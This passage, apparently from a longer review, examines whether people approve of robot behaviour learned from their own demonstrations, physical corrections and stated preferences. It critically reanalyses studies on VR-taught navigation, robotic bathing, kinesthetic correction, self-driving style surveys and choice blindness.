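People had more freedom in an experiment by de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues (2022), reported in *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations*. Twenty-four people without robotics expertise taught a small wheeled robot to drive past them in a corridor and in a room, and the researchers did not tell them what a good path looked like. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and used a handheld controller to draw paths on the floor, squeezing a trigger to set the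 robot's speed. They drew three to five paths for each of four positions in each place, which took about 20 minutes in all.

The simulated robot drove each path as soon as the person had drawn it, and the person could then keep the path or redraw it. The training data therefore contained only demonstrations that the people who drew them had watched and accepted. The drivers in Basu and colleagues' study could not reject a recording after seeing it from the passenger's seat. A person drawing a path for a robot is also already in the position of someone the robot will pass, so there is less reason to expect the gap that the driving studies found between how people drive and how they want to be driven.

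De Heuvel and colleagues trained a separate controller for each person and each place by combining reinforcement learning with imitation. They wrote the reward themselves: −5 for a collision, −2.5 for running out of time, and +5 for reaching the goal. For imitation, they penalized the squared difference between the controller's commands and those in the demonstrations. They gave the reward for reaching the goal only on the demonstrated paths. Otherwise, because the algorithm weights early rewards more than late ones, the robot would have learned to take the shortest route at top speed and barely miss the person.

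The controller optimized a reward that was the same for everyone and had no term for how anyone wanted the robot to pass. Personal style came from imitation and from the extra value placed on demonstrated paths. Approval of the robot is therefore approval of imitation that reinforcement learning extended to new situations, not of an inferred reward.

In a second session, participants watched their own controller and two others in virtual reality. One of the others used a social cost model, which penalizes the robot for coming near people, and the other used the Dynamic Window Approach, a standard method of avoiding obstacles. Participants rated their own controller better than both on comfort, unpleasant closeness and preference (p < .001 in every comparison).

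These preferences were close to unanimous. De Heuvel and colleagues report six signed-rank test statistics, ranging from 4.01 to 4.29. With 24 people and no tied scores, the statistic reaches its maximum of 4.29 when everyone favors the same side, so very few people can have rated a standard planner above their own controller.

The participants also watched their own controller drive a physical robot around the room. On five-point scales, they gave it an average of 4.5 for comfort and 4.3 for how well it reflected their preferences. The paper reports standard deviations of 0.1, but whole-number answers averaging 4.5 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.5. The 0.1 is probably the standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average. In that case, most people answered 4 or 5.

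### Personal fit or a better robot?

These ratings show that people liked the robot that had learned from them, but not that they liked it for that reason, since neither of the two competing controllers had learned from anybody. The personalized controllers also took longer routes and kept farther away from the person. In their demonstrations, people kept the robot at least 1.1 m away on average, with a spread of only about 0.2 m. A single controller that stayed 1.1 m from everyone might have received much of the same approval.

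One of the test results supports this concern. De Heuvel and colleagues report no significant difference between the two standard planners, but they list a statistic of 3.61 for unpleasant closeness, which would normally correspond to a p-value of about .0003. If the listed value is right, people clearly distinguished between the two planners even though neither contained any information about them, so general quality could explain the difference but personal fit could not.

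However, the demonstrations did differ in ways that a single controller could not reproduce. One participant had the robot follow a smooth curve and stay in view, while another sent it along the wall, at a greater distance. Having these two people rate each other's controllers would have been a good test. If each had rated the other's controller well below their own, personal fit would have been the likely reason. The researchers had already trained controllers for 24 people in the same two places, so having participants rate someone else's controller would have required more viewing time but no new training.

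The viewing order may also have favored the personalized controller. Everyone saw the social cost model first, the Dynamic Window Approach second and their own controller last, and de Heuvel and colleagues say they cannot rule out an order effect. They did not tell participants which controller was which, but someone who had asked for a robot that follows the wall could easily recognize one that did. Basu and colleagues disguised their replays to prevent this kind of recognition.

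Palan and colleagues' study has the same gap, because its participants compared two robots that had both learned from them. The missing control matters little there, since the task was assigned, but it matters much more in de Heuvel and colleagues' experiment, which studied personal preference.

In the same group's next project, *Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality*, de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues (2022) taught a robot to navigate using a depth camera and to pass moving people. They recorded the demonstrations themselves, about three for each of nine situations, and did not ask any users to judge the result.

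The researchers measured how closely the robot's path matched the demonstrated one with a version of the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that would let a walker follow one path and a dog the other without either turning back. They compared only the stretch before the robot left the demonstrated path for a different goal. The controller that used both the demonstrations and the person's detected position stayed closest to the demonstrated path. Like the evaluators' scores in Wang and colleagues' driving study, this result is evidence of resemblance, not approval.

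### When the robot has to touch someone

A wheeled robot can satisfy almost everyone by keeping its distance, but a robot that washes or dresses a person has to touch them, so the person's preferences concern where it presses and how hard. In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that wipes the limbs of a person lying in bed. Several segments of the arm may rest on the person at once as it reaches across the body, and easing the pressure on the shoulder can increase it on the stomach.

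PrioriTouch handles these conflicts by ranking its objectives. One objective is to follow the wiping path, and each body part has its own objective of keeping the force there below a comfort limit. The controller satisfies the top objective first, then pursues each lower one using only the freedom of movement that remains. When the person says something like "my stomach hurts a bit", the system lowers the limit for the abdomen and the arm withdraws. The system then tries different rankings in a simulated copy of the scene until it finds one that works. This took about 52 seconds on average, and fell to about 30 as the estimates improved.

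The starting limits came from a survey of 98 adults, half of whom reported a disability and 42 of whom were 65 or older. They looked at a sketch of a soft, humanlike home helper and marked where they would accept its touch. Madan and colleagues turned the answers into force limits:

comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × (selections of this body part / selections of the most popular part)

A body part that people selected half as often as the most popular one therefore gets a limit of 35% of the force that causes pain. The formula uses willingness to be touched in a place as a measure of how much force is comfortable there, but people may refuse touch for privacy in places where firm pressure would not hurt. The survey gave older and disabled people a say in the robot's starting behavior, but they were imagining a robot, and as a group they did not take part in the bathing trials.

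Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried PrioriTouch in those trials. They practiced acting as someone with limited mobility, then lay still while the arm wiped ground coffee off their arms and legs. For care that involves this kind of contact, seven of the eight preferred PrioriTouch to a simpler rule that moved an objective up the ranking whenever the force passed its limit. If people had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time.

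| Average rating out of 5 | Simpler rule | PrioriTouch |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

The two methods differed most in how well the robot cleaned. Both scored close to the maximum for safety and comfort, so neither could score much higher than the other. Participants may therefore have preferred PrioriTouch because it removed more coffee, although one said that its contacts "felt seamless and natural". The simpler rule also responded to what happened during the wipe, so the study compared two ways of setting priorities and did not isolate the value of learning about a particular person.

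The trials provide little evidence of how disabled people would judge the robot. The participants could feel where the arm pressed, say so at once, and pull away if something went badly wrong. Some people with paralysis can't do one or more of these things. Someone with a spinal cord injury may have no feeling where the robot presses, and so wouldn't complain about a force that was injuring them. People who depend on daily help might also tolerate more discomfort than a volunteer would, or object to things a volunteer would put up with for an hour. Madan and colleagues intend to use the system with people who have limited mobility, but say that it first needs better sensing, simulation and planning.

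The study also doesn't show what people think of robots that learn from their demonstrations. The wiping path came from remote steering of the arm, and the participants taught the robot only by describing how the contact felt. They approved of an adjustment they had asked for in words. Robots that learn from a push on the arm also rely on bodily contact, but the person supplies the force.

### Disabled and older people as judges

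No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked disabled or older people to judge a robot trained on their own demonstrations. One likely reason is that giving demonstrations requires physical control that many of these people lack. Palan and colleagues' participants had trouble steering a robot arm with a keyboard, and a person with weak or shaking hands would probably give even less informative demonstrations.

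The closest study used spoken or typed comments instead of demonstrations. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), the participants were ten adults with partial or complete paralysis from conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). They watched videos of a mobile robot fetching objects in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen and commented on its behavior. A language model turned their comments into rules for the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it announced its actions. For example, a rule might have the robot keep a medium distance by default and a larger one when approaching the person's side.

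The participants then reviewed the rules drawn from their own comments. They largely agreed that the settings were appropriate and said they would be willing to use the robot. Three occupational therapists independently reviewed the rules and also judged that the rules matched what each person had asked for. Because the preferences were the participants' own, the study is more relevant than one with an assigned goal. But the rules had not yet run on a robot, so people were approving a plan rather than behavior they had seen. Shankar and colleagues also did not compare the rules with ones made by another method or for another person.

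The experiment shows how tiring other ways of teaching can be. Comparing every pair of settings would have required 153 questions. Participants had answered about 41 when the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, and they found it exhausting. Giving feedback in words took about six minutes. DemPref asks 15 questions, fewer than these participants answered, but its 45-second wait before each one would add more than 11 minutes, and it would still need a demonstration to start from.

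Other recent experiments include either the people assistive robots are meant to help or a measure of whether people approve of the robot's behavior, but not both. In *AnyUser* (2026), ten elderly adults were among 32 people who instructed household robots by sketching. An expert observer judged whether the robot had completed each task, and completion rates ranged from 85.7% to 96.4% across the study's four groups. The completion rate doesn't measure whether the older participants liked the way the robot worked. *GRACE* (2025) asked people how comfortable they were when a robot handed them a remote control, a prescription bottle or a water bottle. The researchers chose these objects based on the priorities of people with ALS, but the participants were simulating physical limitations.

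*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that will come closer to testing demonstrations in care. In a real home environment, people who look after older adults, including doctors, nurses, therapists, relatives, friends and neighbors, will teach a pair of robot arms over up to three visits. On the last visit they will choose their own tasks. The robot will play back what it has learned, and the researchers will compare how well people think it performed with how well it did. They will also measure trust and acceptance.

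The robot will learn by imitation, using a method that adapts demonstrated movements to new object positions without inferring a reward. The design otherwise has much of what the earlier experiments lacked, since people will bring their own goals, give their own demonstrations and watch a physical robot act on them. However, caregivers will be the ones who teach and judge the robot. A nurse who demonstrates how to help someone dress may work faster than she would want a robot to dress her, much as the hypothetical driver from earlier wanted a longer gap once she became a passenger. But the robot would be dressing someone else, whose preferences the nurse's demonstrations may not show and whose approval the study will not measure.

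## Do people approve of what a robot learns from being pushed and guided by hand?

People who struggle to steer a robot arm from a keyboard can often move it by hand. In kinesthetic teaching, a person gives a demonstration by physically guiding the arm through a whole task. A correction is a push that changes part of a motion the robot is already carrying out. Engineers have usually treated such pushes as disturbances. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm gives way like a spring when pushed and returns to its planned path when released.

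Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treated a person's push on a robot arm as evidence about that person's reward. The participants judged an arm that optimized a reward inferred from their own pushes. They taught it with corrections rather than full demonstrations, and the experimenters chose the goal. The work builds on two conference papers by Bajcsy and colleagues, *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2017) and *Learning from physical human corrections, one feature at a time* (2018).

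### How a push changes the weights

The force acts at one moment, so the robot first has to work out what whole path the person would prefer. It bends its planned path around the point of the push, much as an elastic band would bend, and keeps the start and end fixed. It then adds up the features along the planned path, ξᵣ, and the bent path, ξₕ, and shifts each weight by the difference:

w_new = w_old + α · (Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ))

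The number α sets how far one push can move the weights. The robot then plans the best path under the new weights and repeats the process for as long as the push lasts.

The rule comes from the Boltzmann-rational model, with approximations that make it fast enough to run during contact. The robot assumes that the bent path is better for the person than the planned one, and looks for weights that maximize the gap in reward, w · (Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)). Maximizing the gap alone would push the weights toward infinity, so the robot subtracts a penalty of ‖w − w_old‖²/(2α) for moving away from its starting estimate. For a single push, setting the slope of this penalized gap to zero gives the rule above. Here α is the variance of the robot's prior belief about the weights, so a robot that starts out less certain learns more from each push.

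Suppose a robot is carrying a mug and scores paths from 0 to 1 on two features, how close the mug is to the table and how upright it stays. Its planned path scores 0.3 for closeness and 0.9 for uprightness. A person pushes the arm down, and the new path scores 0.7 for closeness but 0.8 for uprightness, because the wrist tipped slightly. If the old weights were 0 and 0.5 and α is 0.5, the new weight on closeness is 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the new weight on uprightness is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The robot will now carry the mug lower, as the person wanted, but it will also give slightly less weight to keeping the mug level.

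A robot that learns a reward from a push can apply the correction beyond the place where the person pushed, while a robot that only adopts the bent path cannot. If someone presses the arm closer to one table, the robot that learns a reward will also move closer to a second table later in the task. When Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the robot to avoid a laptop, the robot that learned a reward followed the desired path after four corrections, fewer than a robot that only bent its path needed.

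### An arm that learns and an arm that springs back

In the first of two experiments, ten people with technical backgrounds corrected a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup. The arm tipped the cup in one task, carried it too high above the table in another, and passed over a laptop in a third. Each participant worked with an arm that learned from the corrections and one under impedance control. The learning arm was already given the relevant feature for each task, so it had to learn only that feature's weight.

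People spent less time correcting the learning arm and used less force, and it came closer to the desired behavior (p < .0001 for all three measures). On seven-point scales, they rated it an average of 5.10 for understanding what they wanted and 4.80 for collaboration, compared with 1.70 and 1.80 for the other arm. All ten people must have rated the learning arm higher for understanding, because the average gap of 3.4 points could not otherwise have produced the reported test statistic (F = 118.56).

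However, the understanding score partly measures whether people noticed that one arm could learn. One of its four items was "The robot learned from my corrections", which was false for an arm that always went back to its old path. Losey and colleagues conclude that participants preferred the learning robot, but their survey had no question about which robot participants preferred or whether they liked how it moved.

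Participants did not find the learning arm more predictable. They rated how easy it was to anticipate the robot's response to a correction at 4.70 for the learning arm and 4.90 for the other arm (p = .82), and a question about surprising responses also showed no significant difference (p = .37). An arm that springs back is easy to anticipate, whereas a push on the learning arm can change the rest of its route. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would "seem to fall into another mode". So people could recognize that the robot had learned the right thing without being able to tell what it would do next. Their approval therefore applied to the paths they had seen, and is weaker evidence of whether they would approve of what the same reward would produce elsewhere.

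### What did the person mean to change?

The tipped mug in the example is a case of unintended learning. To reduce such learning, Losey and colleagues tried updating only the weight on the feature that a push changed most. The push in the example changed closeness by 0.4 and uprightness by only 0.1, so the weight on closeness would rise to 0.2 and the weight on uprightness would stay at 0.5. The method fails if the accidental change is the larger one. If the push had raised closeness by 0.3 and lowered uprightness by 0.4, the robot would have cut the weight on uprightness to 0.3 and left the weight on closeness unchanged.

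Twelve people compared this method with updating all the weights at once. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers had set the true weights, so they could measure how well the robot recovered them.

When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time produced final weights that matched the true ones better (p < .0001) and a planned path with less regret. When only the height weight was wrong, the overall match did not differ significantly between methods. The one-at-a-time method did better on the cup's angle, which was already right, but worse on its height (p < .001). This may be because some pushes lowered the cup more than they tilted it, so the robot ignored the accidental tilt, while others mostly tilted it, so the robot learned nothing about the height. Across both tasks, the one-at-a-time method made fewer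 updates in the wrong direction.

Participants noticed some of this. They thought the one-at-a-time robot updated more correctly (p = .031) and was less likely to learn something they then had to undo (p < .01). But their ratings of the statement "I successfully taught the robot how to do the task" did not differ significantly between the two methods.

One reason may be that people saw the path the arm took but not the weights the robot had learned. The two methods showed no significant overall difference in the regret of that path. Participants also affected the path themselves, since someone who holds the arm at the right height produces a good run even if the robot has the wrong weights. It would be fairer to ask about success after the robot repeats the task without anyone touching it. The sample was also small, and a single question is a coarse measure.

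The researchers told participants which method was running and how it worked, which could have influenced their ratings of how correctly the robot updated. Someone who had just heard that the robot changes one thing at a time might be more likely to say that it left the other things alone. Still, the recorded weights support what participants said, so participants were probably not just repeating the description.

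Updating one weight per push doesn't help much when several features change together. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, give the example of someone who drags an arm away from a laptop. This also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They propose that the person sometimes move the laptop instead of the arm, so that only the laptop can explain the change. In a simulated scene with a cup beside the laptop, none of their four models could learn from arm movements that only the laptop mattered. One came close when the laptop moved instead. The researchers supplied all the teaching examples themselves and haven't run a user study, so it isn't known whether people would find this a natural way to correct a robot.

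### Whose objective did the robot understand?

Losey and colleagues expected participants to want different things and could not observe those preferences, so they chose the objective themselves. Before each task, they showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one. The ratings therefore measure how well participants conveyed an assigned goal. A participant who would have been happy with a cup carried high still had to press the arm down, and could sincerely report afterwards that the robot had understood.

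The ratings still have some value. A robot that can't learn a goal its teacher knows exactly is unlikely to do better with a vague personal one. An assigned goal also lets researchers compare people's ratings with the robot's measured error.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, made this comparison with four learning methods. In their own method, a neural network scores each state of the robot directly, so it does not need a list of features. The network learns from comparisons. The program makes slightly bent copies of each demonstration and trains the network to score the original above them. When the person corrects a stretch of motion, the network learns to score the correction above the stretch it replaced and above bent copies of the correction. If the person chooses between whole trajectories,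 it learns to score the chosen one higher. An optimizer then finds the path with the highest total score.

Fifteen people took part in three groups of five, and each group taught the robot one assigned task: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping the arm away from the person, or scooping and pouring with a cup. Participants could choose where in a marked region the motion should end. Each person taught the robot from scratch with all four methods, giving six inputs per method. For Mehta and Losey's method, the inputs were two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings.

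The first competing method was behavior cloning, a form of imitation learning. The second was adversarial IRL, which infers a reward, optimizes behavior for it, and compares that behavior with the person's to improve the reward. The third, originally developed for Atari video games, starts from two demonstrations and learns a reward from four choices. The table compares Mehta and Losey's method with each of them.

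| Compared with | Time to teach and run | Significantly lower regret | Rated a better learner | Preferred for future use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | About 10 minutes, the same as their method | In one task of three | Yes | No significant difference |
| Adversarial IRL | Over 15 minutes | In all three tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Atari method | Over 15 minutes | In all three tasks | Yes | Yes |

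The adversarial IRL condition is especially relevant because it optimized a reward inferred from people's own demonstrations. Participants could have corrected parts of the robot's motion, but after two demonstrations it was still so far from doing the task that they chose to keep demonstrating the whole task. They then rated it a worse learner, which matched its higher measured regret. As in Palan and colleagues' study, people rejected IRL from demonstrations alone when it failed at an assigned task. But six demonstrations are very few for a method that has to train a policy by trial and error, so the result doesn't show whether people would approve of adversarial IRL if it had learned the task well.

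Participants rated Mehta and Losey's robot a better learner than one trained with behavior cloning, although its regret was significantly lower in only one task. They may have responded to something that regret doesn't measure, such as jerky motion. Or the robot's regret may have been lower in the other tasks too, but the tests were too weak to show it, since each test compared only five people while the ratings pooled all 15.

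When rating their willingness to use a method again, participants significantly preferred Mehta and Losey's method only to the two that took longer, and the researchers acknowledge that waiting time may have affected these ratings. Participants also rated the method a better learner than behavior cloning, which took the same time, so waiting can't explain that difference. The learning ratings are therefore better evidence about the behavior than the preference ratings. Participants did not find Mehta and Losey's method significantly easier to teach with.

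All these methods assume that what a person does is, on average, better than the alternatives. Mehta and Losey point out that a person's physical limits can consistently violate this assumption. If a teacher cannot reach the far side of a table, every demonstration will stop short of it, and more demonstrations will repeat the error. The teacher could still choose correctly between two trajectories that go all the way across.

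### Is guiding by hand satisfying because it works?

People often like guiding an arm by hand, and this may affect what they say about the result. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people teach assigned tasks by hand guidance, joystick and hand gestures. The robot replayed each recording, with no reward inferred. Participants were most satisfied with the quality of their teaching when they had guided the arm by hand, at an average of 5.86 out of 7. (That average fits seven respondents, so one person probably did not answer.)

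The replays don't explain the difference, since their success rates, averaged over the seven versions of the tasks, were about 77% for hand guidance and 78% for the joystick. After hand guidance, the robot succeeded 88.0% of the time at picking up a peg, 83.0% at touching a point with a probe and 58.1% at wrapping a cable. With the joystick, it did better with the peg and slightly worse at the other two. Vanc and colleagues collected the ratings after the demonstrations, so participants may not have seen the replays. They did know that hand guidance had been quicker, less frustrating and less mentally demanding. A person's satisfaction with their teaching is therefore weak evidence that they would approve of what the robot does with it.

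Guiding a robot by hand also takes physical effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* compares two separate groups of 12 people, one that chose between trajectories and one that guided an arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, the average score for physical demand was 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for guiding.

It is also hard to attend to everything at once while moving an arm. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes someone who keeps a coffee cup upright and avoids collisions, but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the laptop didn't matter or the person was too busy to control that distance. The researchers represent this by giving each feature its own reliability, βᵢ, in place of a single β for the whole demonstration:

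P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + βₖwₖΦₖ(ξ))

A demonstration depends only on the product βᵢwᵢ, so if βᵢ is near zero, any weight wᵢ fits equally well. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names them, and asks the person to demonstrate again with those features in mind. People who received this explanation gave more informative demonstrations than people who received no guidance or only watched the robot.

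### Pushing toward a goal of one's own

Recent studies still tend to assign participants a goal, as *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* did, even some that infer rewards without physical contact. *CRED* (2026) had people choose between robot trajectories, with instructions written to define a true reward. For example, the instructions warned that crossing grass might use more energy.

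Collecting more corrections doesn't necessarily tell us more about whether people approve of what a robot learns. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 120 people made 3,585 corrections. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their feedback and that they would earn a bonus for successful trials, but the robot followed preset waypoints and everyone received the full bonus. The data can show when and how people intervene, but no participant experienced a robot that had learned from their corrections.

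Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people, apparently from the same experiment, in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. Nobody can observe a person's true values directly, so they tested the values learned from these corrections by using them to infer the person's goal and predict corrections. They caution that a correction may show only an acceptable recovery from what the robot was doing, rather than the behavior the person wants most.

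This matters more when people have their own goals. Someone might want a cup carried 10 cm above the table but accept any height up to 20 cm. If the robot starts at 40 cm, she may press it down until it plans a path at 20 cm and then stop, because pushing takes effort. The learned weights would then favor a height of about 20 cm, and she would probably approve of the result if asked. Losey and colleagues' participants also had a reason to stop early, since the researchers asked them to interact as little as possible, but they had seen the path they were aiming for.

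In Madan and colleagues' bathing trials, participants judged how comfortable the robot's touch was on their own bodies, which is closer to a personal standard. But they taught the robot by speaking to it rather than pushing it.

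## Do these judgments match what people say they want?

People can also tell researchers directly what they want by answering a survey before they encounter the machine, stating how much each feature matters to them, or choosing between behaviors that researchers show them. Each method can reveal something that a rating of the learned behavior leaves out.

The invented passenger might give a high rating to a car that keeps a 1.0 s gap, although she would rather have 1.5 s. A survey could have found her preference before anyone built the car, and could have asked hundreds of people about roads that no simulator has shown them. Weights carry more information because they describe how she trades one aim against another. If she writes 1 for delay and 2.25 for danger, a planner can calculate that her best gap is √(2.25/2), or about 1.06 s, on a day when delay matters twice as much to her. A choice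 between a 1.0 s car and a 1.5 s car would also reveal her preference, and she would not have to imagine how a gap feels or put a number on it.

### A survey of 352 people

The driving experiments described earlier had at most a few dozen passengers each. Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?* (2021), surveyed 352 people recruited through social media, a polling website and emails to students and faculty. The survey asked people how they drive, including speed, lane changes and braking, and then asked similar questions about how a self-driving car should drive with them in it. Cautious answers scored 0, moderate ones 0.5 and aggressive ones, such as driving more than 5 mph over the limit on the highway, 1. Each person received one score for their own driving and one for how they wanted the car to drive, both averaged over six matching questions.

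People's own driving scored 0.482 on average, and the car they wanted scored 0.381. Changing one of the six answers by one step, such as from over the speed limit to at the limit, moves a score by about 0.083, so the average gap is little more than one step on one question. The gap is in the same direction as in Basu and colleagues' replay study.

The paper concludes that most people want a less aggressive version of their own driving, but this does not follow from the averages. Craig and Nojoumian used the Mann-Whitney U test, which treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different people. It shows that scores for the desired car were lower overall, but not how many people wanted a gentler car. If 40% of people wanted a car that scored 0.25 below their own driving and everyone else wanted an exact match, the average gap would still be 0.10. The survey collected both scores from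 each person, so subtracting one from the other would show whether most people wanted a gentler car.

Women's average fell from 0.470 for their own driving to 0.336 for the car they wanted, and men's from 0.497 to 0.439. Craig and Nojoumian attribute the difference between men and women to men driving more aggressively and so expecting a more aggressive car. But men and women differed by only 0.027 in how they said they drive, and by 0.103 in the car they wanted. Driving style probably explains only a small part of the larger difference.

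Trust in the technology may explain more. People who distrusted self-driving cars, or felt neutral about them, wanted a car that drove significantly more gently than they did. People who trusted the cars showed no significant gap, and Craig and Nojoumian infer that this group wants a car that drives as they do. That inference is too strong, because a test on part of the sample can easily miss a gap of this size. If the pattern is real, some of what people say about driving style reflects how much they trust the car. A person might ask for a long following distance because she doubts the car will brake in time, but accept her usual distance if she trusted the car.

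Few of the survey's respondents can have known what it is like to ride in a fully self-driving car, which makes their stated preferences less reliable. They may also have been wrong about how they drive themselves, as Basu and colleagues' passengers often were.

### Weights that people wrote themselves

Trinh and colleagues had each participant in their driving task write a reward function before giving any demonstrations. It had five weights, one for each of three lanes, one for collisions and one for the dirt at the side of the road. Participants then demonstrated what the simulated car should do in one situation after another, following their own weights, until the car signaled that it had enough demonstrations. Finally, they watched the behavior the car had learned and rated it from 1 to 5.

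Because the participants had written down their rewards, the researchers could have calculated how much reward each learned policy lost under its teacher's own weights and checked whether people gave lower ratings to the policies that lost more. Few other studies allow this comparison. With 11 people and three rounds of driving each, it would have covered up to 33 pairs of losses and ratings. Trinh and colleagues do not report it, so how closely the ratings agreed with the stated rewards is unknown.

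The reported averages give only a hint. In each of the three rounds, the car used a different rule to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. With the researchers' own rule, based on the car's estimated regret, the car saw demonstrations for 25% of the possible situations, and people rated the result 4.15 on average. With a rule that waited for the learned behavior to stop changing, the car saw demonstrations for 69% of the situations, but the average rating was only 3.00. With a third rule, which checked the learned behavior against demonstrations it had set aside, the figures were 60% and 4.00. If ratings closely followed the stated weights, the extra demonstrations should usually have helped. But the differences between the ratings were not statistically significant, so the low score may be due to chance.

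A mismatch between ratings and weights would also be hard to interpret, because the weights people write may not express what they want. The researchers gave participants an example for someone who wants to keep right and avoid accidents: 1, 2 and 3 for the lanes from left to right, −10 for a collision and −5 for dirt. Under these weights, a car gains 2 points for every step in the right lane instead of the left. If later steps count as much as earlier ones, after more than five steps a car that keeps right and crashes once outscores a car that keeps left and never crashes. Someone who wrote those numbers to express "avoid accidents" would surely reject the car that crashes, so their rating would be a better guide to what they wanted than their weights.

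The same doubt applies to the 8% of driving demonstrations that were suboptimal under people's own weights. Some of them may have shown what the person wanted, and the weights may have been wrong.

### Judging what is on display

For many behaviors, people could not write the weights themselves. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, a neural network compressed each motion of a robot arm into four numbers, and each gesture of a small expressive robot called Blossom into six. The learner put weights on these numbers, which have no everyday names. Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 taught the arm how to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught Blossom how to express happiness, sadness and anger. They ranked three motions at a time, for five minutes with each of three algorithms.

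Participants could press a "View Predicted Best" button at any point to watch the motion that maximized the reward the robot had estimated for them. They could also save the best motion they had seen so far in a "Favorite" box. Because participants could compare the two motions, these features could have directly tested whether they endorsed the robot's prediction. The paper does not report how often people pressed the button, what they thought of the motion it showed, or whether seeing it changed their later rankings.

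Its results instead compare the three algorithms that picked which motions to show. One, called information gain, showed the motions whose ranking would reveal the most about the weights. These were easy to tell apart, but many were poor. CMA-ES, a general optimization method, moved toward motions like those people had ranked highly, so the options improved but became harder to distinguish. The paper's own algorithm combined the two approaches. Participants ranked it highest, at an average of 1.48 on a scale from 0 (worst of the three) to 2 (best), compared with 0.89 for CMA-ES and 0.63 for information gain.

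Results from simulated users suggest why information gain came last. With eight features, it estimated their weights about as accurately as the combined algorithm did (0.85 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect). But the motions it displayed had an average reward of about zero, compared with 0.75 for the combined algorithm. If the same happened with the real participants, information gain learned their preferences about as well as the other algorithms did, but came last because it kept showing them motions they disliked. Participants also thought it adapted to them less than the combined algorithm did (4.48 against 5.18, on a scale from 0 to 8). People's view of a robot's learning may therefore depend more on the examples they see than on the reward it has inferred.

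The way researchers display a robot's motion may also affect how people judge it. Participants in several of the studies described earlier judged robots on a screen or through a headset. To test whether the display matters, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (*The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, 2025) showed 31 people pairs of paths that a small wheeled robot could take past a person. Each participant saw the same 25 pairs three times, in random order: in virtual reality, in a video from above, and in a video from the standpoint of the person in the scene.

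| Displays compared | Same path chosen in both |
|---|---|
| Virtual reality and video from above | 69.2% |
| Virtual reality and first-person video | 68.6% |
| The two videos | 67.0% |

People changed their choice on about three pairs in ten. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences shift between displays, but nobody judged the same pairs twice on the same display, so there is no baseline for ordinary inconsistency. If a person has a favorite in every pair and picks it 81% of the time on any display, two of her answers about the same pair will agree with probability 0.81² + 0.19², or 69%. She would then change her choice about as often as people did in the study, even though her favorites stayed the same. The Boltzmann-rational model would predict this kind of inconsistency between two paths of similar reward. The figures also barely depend on which displays are compared, as one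 would expect if most of the changes were noise.

The direction of the changes is better evidence that the display had some effect. When people's choices differed between displays, they tended to prefer shorter, straighter paths on the flat screens and, in virtual reality, longer paths that kept the robot farther from the person. Random wavering would not favor either kind of path on average. The researchers did not test these tendencies statistically, because they had not controlled how the two paths in each pair differed.

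For each display, they also trained a reward and a controller on all participants' choices. The controller based on virtual reality kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 m from the person, compared with 1.28 m for the first-person video and 1.20 m for the view from above. The researchers report only one controller per display, so differences this small could come from chance in the training. No participants judged the resulting controllers. Participants said they felt more confident in their evaluations in virtual reality, which makes it a reasonable choice for judging distance, but their confidence isn't evidence that their judgments were consistent.

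### Do people notice when a choice is not theirs?

Beyond asking whether people's statements and ratings agree, psychologists have questioned whether people would even notice if someone attributed the wrong preference to them. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

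Of 354 such swaps, people noticed 46 at once, or 13%. Counting everything they said later, they detected no more than 26%. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the faces looked very different. Independent raters found people's reasons for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real ones. Some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

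Others have replicated the low rate of immediate detection. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people in Singapore who judged faces on a computer noticed 16.9% of swaps at once. Their preferences also shifted toward the face they had supposedly chosen, but the shift lasted minutes and was gone when the researchers retested them days or weeks later. Most robot studies collect ratings within the same session, when such a shift could still affect the answers.

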